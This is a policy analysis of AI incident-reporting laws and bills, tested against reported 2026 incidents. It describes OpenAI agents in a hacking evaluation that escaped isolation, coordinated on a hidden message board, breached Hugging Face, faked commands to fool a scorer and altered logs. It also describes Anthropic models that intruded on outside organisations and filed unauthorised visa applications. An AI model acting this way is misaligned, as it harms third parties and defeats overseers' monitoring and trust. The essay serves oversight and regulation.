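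Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that reveals failures of safety or security. An agent's first escape from a sealed network would easily meet this test, but its fiftieth escape through the same flaw would hardly change anyone's view. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events may become less important to report once people understand them. They would apply the broad test only to light reporting duties and keep narrower triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

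The objection is that the developer decides for itself whether it must report. It has to guess what the government believes, decide whether a new fact would change that belief, and then report the fact even though this may invite regulation. A company that would rather not report can always say it thought the event was unimportant. Every trigger leaves some room for this, since somebody must decide whether an agent's action was "significant" or whether the model caused an injury, but here the whole duty depends on the company's opinion.

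The chemical rule limits the company's discretion. Whether a company must report depends on what the information reasonably supports, whatever the company privately concluded. The EPA considers that a business has obtained information as soon as any officer or employee capable of understanding its significance has it. It also expects companies to set up internal procedures for passing such information on. If they don't, employees who understand the information remain personally responsible for getting it to the EPA.

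These safeguards have not made the duty easy to apply. Companies raised questions about the part of the EPA's 1978 guidance that covered environmental contamination, and the agency suspended that part in 1991. When it proposed new wording in 1993, it received comments from 49 companies and industry associations. Commenters wanted as many "bright lines" as possible, and some proposed a decision tree. The EPA made the test more concrete in a 1995 draft. For instance, contamination had to be previously unsuspected, and companies could compare their measurements with published benchmark levels. The EPA did not publish the final guidance until 2003. In 1991 it had also offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for studies they should already have reported, which suggests it believed many were missing.

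Developers of unreleased AI models would be even harder to check, because independent scientists can often obtain a chemical and test it, but nobody outside a company can test a model that it keeps to itself. A finding that the company wrongly judges unimportant may never come to light. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the definition by regulation and giving authorities power to investigate after a serious event. Another remedy would be to use importance as a catch-all alongside a control trigger, so that the company's opinion matters only for events that no firmer rule covers.

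### Periodic reports and the duty to look

The drug rule also requires regular reports, even when nothing dramatic has happened. A company must report every quarter for the first three years after its drug is approved and every year after that. Each report includes the reactions that did not require a fast report, an analysis of them, and what the company has done in response. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty by requiring regular summaries of risk from internal use.

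A regulator will notice if a periodic report fails to arrive, whereas the absence of an incident report could mean either that nothing happened or that the company kept quiet. Periodic reports can also reveal slow trends and collect small anomalies that mean little individually. Arnold and Llerena cite evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who say that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments before a release. Periodic reports come too slowly to help in an emergency, so they have to be required alongside one of the faster triggers.

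A periodic report can contain only what the company has found. If the company only has to report the results of its risk assessments, it can shorten the report by doing fewer assessments or doing them less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments themselves.

Such requirements are an example of what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in a 2003 article, called *management-based regulation*. Management-based rules require a company to look for hazards in its own operations, choose measures against them and check that the measures work, whereas traditional rules prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. A legislator can therefore require a company to search for hazards that the legislator cannot name. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ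 widely and the regulator has difficulty measuring results, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

The drug rule is partly management-based, since it requires companies to promptly review reports of reactions from any source, including unpublished papers, and to have written procedures for finding, evaluating and reporting them. In AI, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA resembles a voluntary management-based rule. A developer that followed it would first define what each agent may do and which systems it may reach. It would then set criteria for incidents and near misses, and monitor the agents' reasoning and actions as well as network traffic. It would also plant "canaries", which reveal an agent that has left its boundaries, and rehearse its response. Before a training run or test, it would assess the risks, and its leaders would have to be satisfied with the result.

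The weakness of management-based regulation is that a regulator can check whether a plan exists more easily than whether it is any good. A company may search conscientiously in the wrong places, or produce the paperwork without much of a search. A duty to search also does not remove the need for a reporting trigger. A company that monitors its agents well will find more anomalies, and it still has to decide which ones to report.

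### Breadth against volume

The way a regulator handles trivial reports determines how broad its reporting trigger can be. Suppose, for example, that developers record 10,000 anomalies a year, from crashed programs to agents probing a firewall. Only 20 are informative, meaning that an expert who studied them would revise an opinion about some risk. The regulator's staff need five hours per report.

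In the last row of the table, a member of staff first spends 15 minutes screening each of the 1,000 reports, which takes 250 hours. 100 reports pass this screen, including 14 of the 17 informative ones, and reading all 100 in full takes another 500 hours.

| Trigger | Reports received | Informative reports found, out of 20 | Staff hours | Hours per informative report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
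| List of behaviours | 50 | 6 | 250 | 42 |
| Control, all read in full | 1,000 | 17 | 5,000 | 294 |
| Control, with a first screen | 1,000 | 14 | 750 | 54 |

It is more sensible to compare triggers by the hours needed for each additional informative report than by average hours per informative report, because the harm trigger has the best average but misses 19 of the 20. Moving from the harm trigger to the list takes 240 more hours and finds five more informative reports, at 48 hours each. Moving from the list to the control trigger without a screen finds 11 more, at about 432 hours each. With the screen, the control trigger finds eight more than the list for 500 extra hours, or about 63 hours each.

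A regulator willing to spend 100 hours on one more informative report should therefore choose the list if it has no screen and the control trigger if it has one. It should drop the screen and read everything only if it would spend more than about 1,400 hours on one more informative report, because recovering each of the three that the screen loses takes about that many hours.

Triage matters even more if the number of staff is fixed. With 750 hours and no screen, the regulator could read only 150 of the 1,000 control reports. If it picked them at random, it would find two or three informative ones on average, fewer than the six it would get from the list. A broad trigger without triage can leave the government knowing less than a narrow one would.

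Screening by the regulator doesn't reduce the companies' work, because they still have to write all 1,000 reports. The EPA estimated in 2003 that a first report under the chemical rule took 27 hours to prepare and a follow-up five. At that rate, 1,000 first reports on AI would take companies 27,000 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting a company send a simple notice first, and the details later or on request, when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. If the regulator used this method for every report and requested details only for the 100 that passed its screen, companies would spend 2,700 hours on full reports, plus the time to write the notices.

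Early figures suggest that the number of reports may be manageable. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author believes the true number is over 80. Even 80 in four months would be 240 a year, which one person could read in full in a year at five hours each. But the companies chose to disclose most of these events, and a compulsory trigger that included near misses would produce many more reports.

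Broad reporting rules also meet resistance from industry. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), companies objected to the scope and cost, and CISA acknowledged many requests for lighter burdens and clearer definitions. The final rule was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026.

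Under the drug rule, companies report serious and unexpected reactions quickly and most others in batches, so the agency's staff do not have to treat every case as equally urgent. An AI law could similarly require prompt notice of control incidents and quarterly reports of near misses, with a faster deadline for any near miss that revealed a dangerous new capability.

Screening, whether by a rule or a person, is likely to be worst at recognising undefined hazards. A report of a new kind of hazard may look like a glitch to someone who has 15 minutes to judge it. The regulator could check for missed hazards by reading a random tenth of the 900 rejected reports in full. In the invented example, this would take 450 hours a year and have only about a 27% chance of finding any of the three informative reports. The regulator would be slightly more likely than not to find none in two years.

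Keeping every notice in a searchable form is a cheaper precaution. In the example, each report is informative or uninformative by itself, but several dull reports from different companies may together reveal a common flaw. CISA revised its voluntary cyber-incident form in November 2026 partly for this reason. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that the changes also cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. The form now uses standard terms for attackers' methods, which lets CISA compare reports and find connections between incidents that seemed unrelated. There is no agreed vocabulary yet for how AI agents break their limits, so a regulator would have to develop one from the first reports it received.

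## Which incidents must be reported under today's laws and bills?

The laws already enacted mainly require reports of incidents that cause harm. Of the two main bills in Congress, one would also cover losses of control that hurt nobody, and the other would cover attempts to evade oversight and certain dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies report incidents, but it did not define what counts as one.

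### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An event qualifies if it meets any one of four descriptions:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out the weights (trained parameters) of a frontier model without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
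- A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Under SB 53, deception is the only type of incident that must be reported even if it causes no harm. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but amendments limited the provisions on model weights and loss of control to incidents that cause death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A developer that discovers a foreign government has stolen its best model therefore does not have to report the theft under the weights provision until someone is killed or injured as a result.

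In the provision on catastrophic risk, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

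It is not entirely clear whether the actual harm must also exceed these figures. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a power grid and two people die, though the attack could have killed hundreds. One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialized and that the deaths resulted from it. The more natural reading is that the risk did not materialize, because the catastrophe never happened.

The thresholds are also inconsistent. The loss-of-control provision sets no minimum for bodily injury, so an escaped model that breaks one person's wrist is reportable, but one that destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone probably is not.

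The deception provision applies only if the model deceives its developer, so deceiving a customer is not enough. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer may have to report it. The wording also does not clearly require the deception to succeed, so this is the one provision that might cover a near miss. The developer must decide whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law does not say how to measure that.

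A report must include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. The developer does not have to identify the cause, name the victims or describe what it has done to prevent a repetition. It may amend the report if it learns more. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a single confidential portal. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary every year. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

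California therefore covers internal use, and large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The clause that sets fines of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers (quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff; Kodama and Chen, 2026). Smaller frontier developers must report the same incidents but face no fine under that clause if they fail to.

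### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same statutory term and basic structure, and their deception provisions are also the only ones that don't require actual harm. Kodama and Chen describe New York's law as "quite similar" to California's, apart from a shorter reporting deadline and more detailed requirements for safety frameworks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

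The three states' definitions are similar but may differ in detail, so a developer would have to compare the wording before assuming that one analysis of an event settled its duties in all three. All three definitions have the same general weakness. If a developer loses control of a model and nobody is injured, it has to report only if it concludes that the model deceived it in a sufficiently dangerous way.

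### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report relevant information about such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

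This definition also requires harm, but much less than California's catastrophe provision does. One death is enough. Breaches of fundamental rights also count, so a discriminatory system could cause a serious incident without physically injuring anyone. The words "directly or indirectly" extend the duty to harm that a model causes through intermediate steps, such as when a person acts on its bad advice.

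Developers can sign and follow the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among its signatories. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance in another way. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of model weights. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not name such breaches. A theft of weights could therefore be reportable in Europe before it injured anyone, unlike in California.

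Signatories to the Code must also report in much more detail than California requires. They must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, set out the corrective measures they have taken or recommended, and include any relevant patterns from monitoring the model after release. They must send further reports until the incident is resolved. They must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents to them, since a developer may otherwise never hear about harm caused by someone else's application.

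A near miss is not a serious incident, but the AI Office can learn of one in two ways. First, when a signatory describes patterns in an incident report, it may include data on related near misses. Second, the Code requires each signatory to give the AI Office a report on its model explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a near miss, has materially undermined the explanation.

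The signatory itself judges materiality. Suppose a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test network. If the company's explanation relied on the firewall, the company could treat the event as proof that the safeguard worked and leave the report unchanged. If the explanation relied on a claim that the agent would not try to escape, the company would find it hard to justify doing nothing. What the AI Office learns about a near miss therefore depends partly on what the company had claimed about its model.

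The European rules apply less clearly to models that a company has not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report an incident during early testing.

### The FRONTIER Act and loss of control without harm

The FRONTIER Act would keep California's four kinds of incident but remove the injury condition from two of them. The U.S. House bill text covers any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control of such model", with no mention of death, injury or damage. The provisions on catastrophic risk and deception stay almost the same. Only one of the four kinds of incident would therefore require actual harm.

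The bill does not define loss of control, so how much this change matters would depend on how the government and the courts interpret the term. Suppose an agent escapes a sealed test network, and its operators notice and shut it down ten minutes later. On a broad reading, the developer lost control when the agent left the network, but on a narrow reading it never did, because it could still stop the agent. The bill lists several subjects on which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may make rules, including the format of reports, but not the definition of an incident. Adding a sentence to the bill that adopts one of these readings would be more useful than adding detail about the form.

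The bill's provision on weights covers unauthorized access even if nothing leaves the company, so an employee who opened a file without permission could trigger a federal report. An outsider's failed attempt to steal the weights would not count, although it might reveal more about the danger. The bill has no general provision for near misses.

Reports would go to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency. Each report would have to include the date, information about the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use, which is similar to what California requires. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation. That power matters for undefined hazards, because officials will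 struggle to recognise what is new about an incident if they learn only its legal category.

The federal bill covers internal use. Its penalty clause applies to every frontier developer, unlike California's, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

### Representative Moran's list of behaviours and capabilities

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a rival bill on 25 June 2026. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists more reportable events, most of which must be reported even if they cause no harm. The Commerce Department would consult AI companies and outside experts and decide which models and developers the law covered, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would not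 have to report anything until the department had decided.

The first item on the list is behaviour indicating that a model is trying to evade human oversight, such as deceiving evaluators or operators, bypassing safeguards, resisting shutdown or seeking unauthorized access to tools or systems. An attempt must be reported even if it fails, and the model need not have deceived its own developer. Behaviour that arose solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it is exempt, but only if the model was not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment.

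This provision sets no minimum level of seriousness. If a coding agent tries a blocked command, fails and looks for another way to do the same thing, it has arguably attempted to circumvent a safeguard. A literal reading could therefore flood the department with trivial reports. The bill directs the Commerce Secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly and to limit undue burdens, which would give the department some room to exclude routine cases.

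Three other items concern capabilities, so they would cover an obedient but dangerous model that a control trigger would miss. A developer would have to report a model that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also have to report evidence that a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. This last item applies only if the model shows the ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally discover such an ability by giving a model a research task, so the condition could exclude most of the evidence the government would want, and deleting those two words would fix this.

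The bill also covers the theft of model weights, attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission.

A separate provision covers near misses. A near miss is reportable if one of the listed events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The text's examples are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of skill or intent, and other luck. The provision would not apply if the developer's own firewall stopped the event.

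The condition makes sense because an escape that only luck prevented is more alarming than one a safeguard stopped. It also reduces the number of reports. But a regulator would want to know if four safeguards had failed before a fifth stopped an agent. Some of these cases would still be reportable as attempts to evade oversight. Others might not be, such as when a user nearly obtained help with a weapon before a filter blocked the answer, unless the capability itself had to be reported.

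Developers would send reports to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs about those the bill specifies. Each report would describe the event or capability, when the developer discovered it, any known cause or safeguard failure, any suspected attacker, and the implications for national security or public safety. Developers would update their reports as they learned more. The required contents are closer to the EU's than to California's.

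Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not mention internal use. It probably still covers internal use, because its duties apply to anyone who develops or trains a designated model, whether or not the model has been released. The exception for certain evaluations would also be unnecessary if the bill did not apply to anything before release. Adding a sentence that explicitly covers internal use would remove the doubt.

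The bill also lets the Secretary add other capabilities, incidents or circumstances to its list by regulation. As of 20 July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) showed no progress on the bill since the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act was also still in committee when its status was last recorded, in September.

### The White House demand of October 2026

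While both bills were pending, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Five days later, after Anthropic told the Force about its model's visa applications and other incidents, the Force's leaders announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation" in the statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

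The statement refers to the Force's own establishment and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, but it cites no law that creates such an obligation. A presidential task force needs authority granted by Congress to impose a binding duty on private companies. Curi and colleagues also note that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Force, was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that the statement had not already made it mandatory.

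Companies may comply anyway. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can already pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that ignored the demand would take a political risk and perhaps a legal one, even though failing to report would not by itself break any law the Force has named.

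The demand's reporting trigger is the broadest of all and the least precise. It applies to all AI companies but does not define an incident, set a threshold, list what a report must include or mention near misses. It evidently covers internal use, because it was a response to a model under test. The leaders also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public. California's law and the reporting provisions of the two bills do not require a developer to inform the victim, so here the White House asked for something useful that the legislators had left out.

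The Force has begun to plan a more definite process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. He will have to decide how literally to take this list, since a jailbreak is any trick that gets a model past its safeguards, and users find new ones all the time.

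### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Trigger | Harm needed? | Internal use | Near misses | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury after weight theft or loss of control; catastrophe; deception of the developer | Yes, except for deception | Covered | Only, perhaps, failed deception | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Yes, except for deception | New York's approach is similar to California's | As in California | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
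| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm or breach of rights; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Usually | Uncertain before release | Through related patterns, or if the provider judges them material | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Access to weights; loss of control; catastrophe; deception of the developer | Only for catastrophe | Covered | No general provision | Bill, in committee in September 2026 |
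| Moran bill | Attempts to evade oversight; dangerous capabilities; theft of weights | No | Probably covered | Covered if only luck or outsiders prevented the event | Bill, in committee in July 2026 |
| White House demand | "Incidents", undefined | Not stated | Covered in practice | Not mentioned | No legal basis cited |

California's law could make a federal standard binding even if Congress passes neither bill. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of California's reporting rules. If it then fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.

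The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which defines a control incident, is one candidate, and any written guidance for Michael's reporting system could be another. Cal OES would first have to find that the document covered everything SB 53 requires developers to report, including harms that do not begin with an agent doing something it wasn't told to do. Even then, each developer could choose the narrower state rule. A developer would have reason to accept the broader rule mainly if it already reported to the federal government and wanted to avoid running two systems.

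## Would those rules have caught the incidents of 2026?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. That conclusion is defensible, but it depends on how one reads a few words in SB 53 about deception and catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act and the federal definition of a control incident would probably both have covered the breach.

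### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in an isolated environment without internet access.

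Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, took full control of one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

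METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

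Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several of these signs. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. A good reporting rule should therefore cover the events of May as well as the breach.

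### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Nobody died or suffered a physical injury, and no catastrophe occurred, so only SB 53's deception provision could apply. In the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the provision applies only if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's "controls or monitoring", does so outside a test designed to elicit deception, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena examined these three conditions in July and found room for doubt about each. They treat the definitions in New York and Illinois as identical to SB 53's, so the same doubts would arise there.

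Before the August investigation, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigation showed that many had. Greenblatt reports that agents in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those examined, made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Agents also altered some activity logs.

The agents, however, were mostly trying to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would disqualify them if it saw how they had found the answers. They "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", though in one of the worst cases an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description. The false commands the investigators saw were tests that anyone reading the transcript would easily notice, and the altered logs were not the ones OpenAI used to produce its transcripts.

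The better argument is probably that a scorer is part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". A company that tests thousands of agents has to supervise them largely through software, and its staff learn what an agent did from the transcripts. The law also refers to deceptive techniques, which can exist whatever the agent's attitude to humans and, arguably, even if nobody is fooled. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a scorer only marks answers, so the agents cheated on a test, which is different from deceiving the company to escape its supervision.

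### Was the test designed to elicit this behaviour?

ExploitGym measures hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. This element is therefore easier to satisfy than the others. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so it would not apply even if OpenAI, which had asked the agents to defeat security measures and had removed safeguards that would have stopped them, should have expected some to defeat the wrong ones.

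Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", which implies a broader exception than the one in the statute. If the law excluded everything that happens during any test, developers would not have to report most of what they learn about unreleased models. Even that broader exception would not cover the May conduct, because it occurred during training.

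### Did the breach demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injury, far short of the deaths or damage in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. More skilful hacking raises the possible damage, but so do most improvements in AI models, and the condition would exclude almost nothing if every improvement counted.

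There is a serious argument the other way, because the same definition lists evasion of the developer's control and cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and the agents arguably did both. The law also counts damage to intangible property, such as data. The agents entered a platform from which many other organizations download software, and an intruder with different aims could have done much more harm with the same access. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators called it a major one in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

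The statute does not say what baseline to use for "increased" risk. If the baseline is what OpenAI and the state believed beforehand, the breach easily qualifies, because it showed that agents could do together what their developer thought it had prevented. If the baseline is the risk that already existed, the breach does not qualify, because it only revealed that risk. The first reading makes more sense in a reporting law, but a company could rely on the second in good faith.

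The provision applies only when all three elements are met, which makes it much narrower than any one element would be alone. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agents' conduct counts as deceiving OpenAI, an 80% chance that the evaluation exception doesn't apply and a 40% chance that the breach demonstrated enough risk. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report is about 26%.

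### California's answer and the notice to Europe

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local's account does not include his reasoning. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so there was not yet any public evidence that agents had falsified records. That evidence strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive but does little to settle the question of catastrophic risk.

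Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible as a general principle, since a law about catastrophic AI risk need not require a report if a criminal gang stole OpenAI's payroll records. But it does not fit this case well, because OpenAI's own models were the attackers. California could exclude such a theft and still require a report of this breach if it used the federal distinction between an AI system as the source of an incident and a computer system as its target.

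At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Reports under the law are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether a year with few reports means few incidents, narrow definitions or companies that failed to report.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research institute GovAI. The notice alone does not show that EU law required it, since a company may report out of caution. Even a compulsory notice would not settle whether the EU rules cover unreleased models, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The Code of Practice's provision on serious cybersecurity breaches may explain the notice better than the Act's definition of a serious incident. Kara criticizes the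 EU for not requiring an independent outside investigation after a notice, or making developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### The same breach under the federal wording

The U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act would cover the breach if it was a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post whose author says they have no legal training, reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The breach clearly qualifies on that reading. It probably also qualifies on the narrower view that a developer keeps control as long as it can switch the model off. OpenAI could in principle have stopped the tests at any time, but for more than a week it did not know it needed to, and Hugging Face had to stop the activity on its own servers.

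OpenAI's lawyers might still argue that July's events were not a loss-of-control incident. In its August account, the company wrote that current models make such incidents possible, which leaves open whether one had already happened. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the bill, had no doubt that it was meant to cover events like the July breakout. She called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, though a court would give one legislator's press statement little weight.

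The choice of reading matters more for the warning signs. OpenAI dates an agent's first unintended internet access to 26 May. On the broad reading, every such escape is a loss of control, so the federal government could have received a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, provided that the people who saw the behaviour told those responsible for reporting. On the narrow reading, the May episode was probably too limited to count. The broad reading would also produce many more reports, since OpenAI later found that agents had probed the limits of their environments more and more often during one training run.

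The breach is clearly a control incident as NIST, the NSA and CISA define the term. The agents had to work separately and without the internet, and they broke both limits without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. OpenAI had told them to hack only the program in their task. An "uninstructed" action must therefore mean one outside the assigned target, or a hacking test could never produce a control incident.

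The agents' communication makes the definition harder to apply. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers and went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". The definition excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", as The National Law Review notes. It covers one or more agents, and no outsider directed this group, but a company could still claim that the second agent was such a source. The agencies could remove the doubt by adding that an instruction from one of the operator's own agents does not count as direction by an adversarial source.

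The late-May episode might be a control incident or a control near miss, depending on whether an agent's unauthorized use of the internet was "significant". A company following the guidance would report either one, but the guidance did not yet exist in May.

### Two cases from Anthropic

The 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted on a live government website involved no break-in and no apparent harm. SB 53 would not cover them, because nobody was hurt and, even if the applications misled the State Department, the law counts only deception of the developer. It is uncertain whether the FRONTIER Act would cover them, since it would be hard to argue that a company has lost control of a model that fills in the wrong form.

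The control-incident definition fits better. The National Law Review notes that the federal document gives unauthorized communication with outside parties as an example, and submitting an application to a government department is that kind of communication. It is less clear whether the action was "significant". One incomplete form might not be, but twenty, filed in both May and August, suggest a fault that nobody had corrected. A report on the first batch might have led to a repair before the second.

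On 30 July Anthropic disclosed more serious events. Its models had broken into three real organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). According to the TechRadar article, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.

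Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these intrusions either. The intrusions also expose a weakness in the control-incident definition. The models had instructions to attack, and they had reason to think that the targets were imaginary. One could say that the models followed their instructions and the humans made the mistake, so the actions do not count as uninstructed. One could equally say that Anthropic had set an implicit limit, that the models should attack only test targets, and the federal document gives exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident. The three organizations suffered an intrusion on either view. A trigger based on unauthorized access to an outsider's systems would cover these cases without anyone having to decide whether the model or the operator was at fault.

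### What would have changed the result

The table applies five possible amendments to California's SB 53, one at a time, to show which conditions caused the law to miss these cases.

| Amendment to SB 53 | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Anthropic's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
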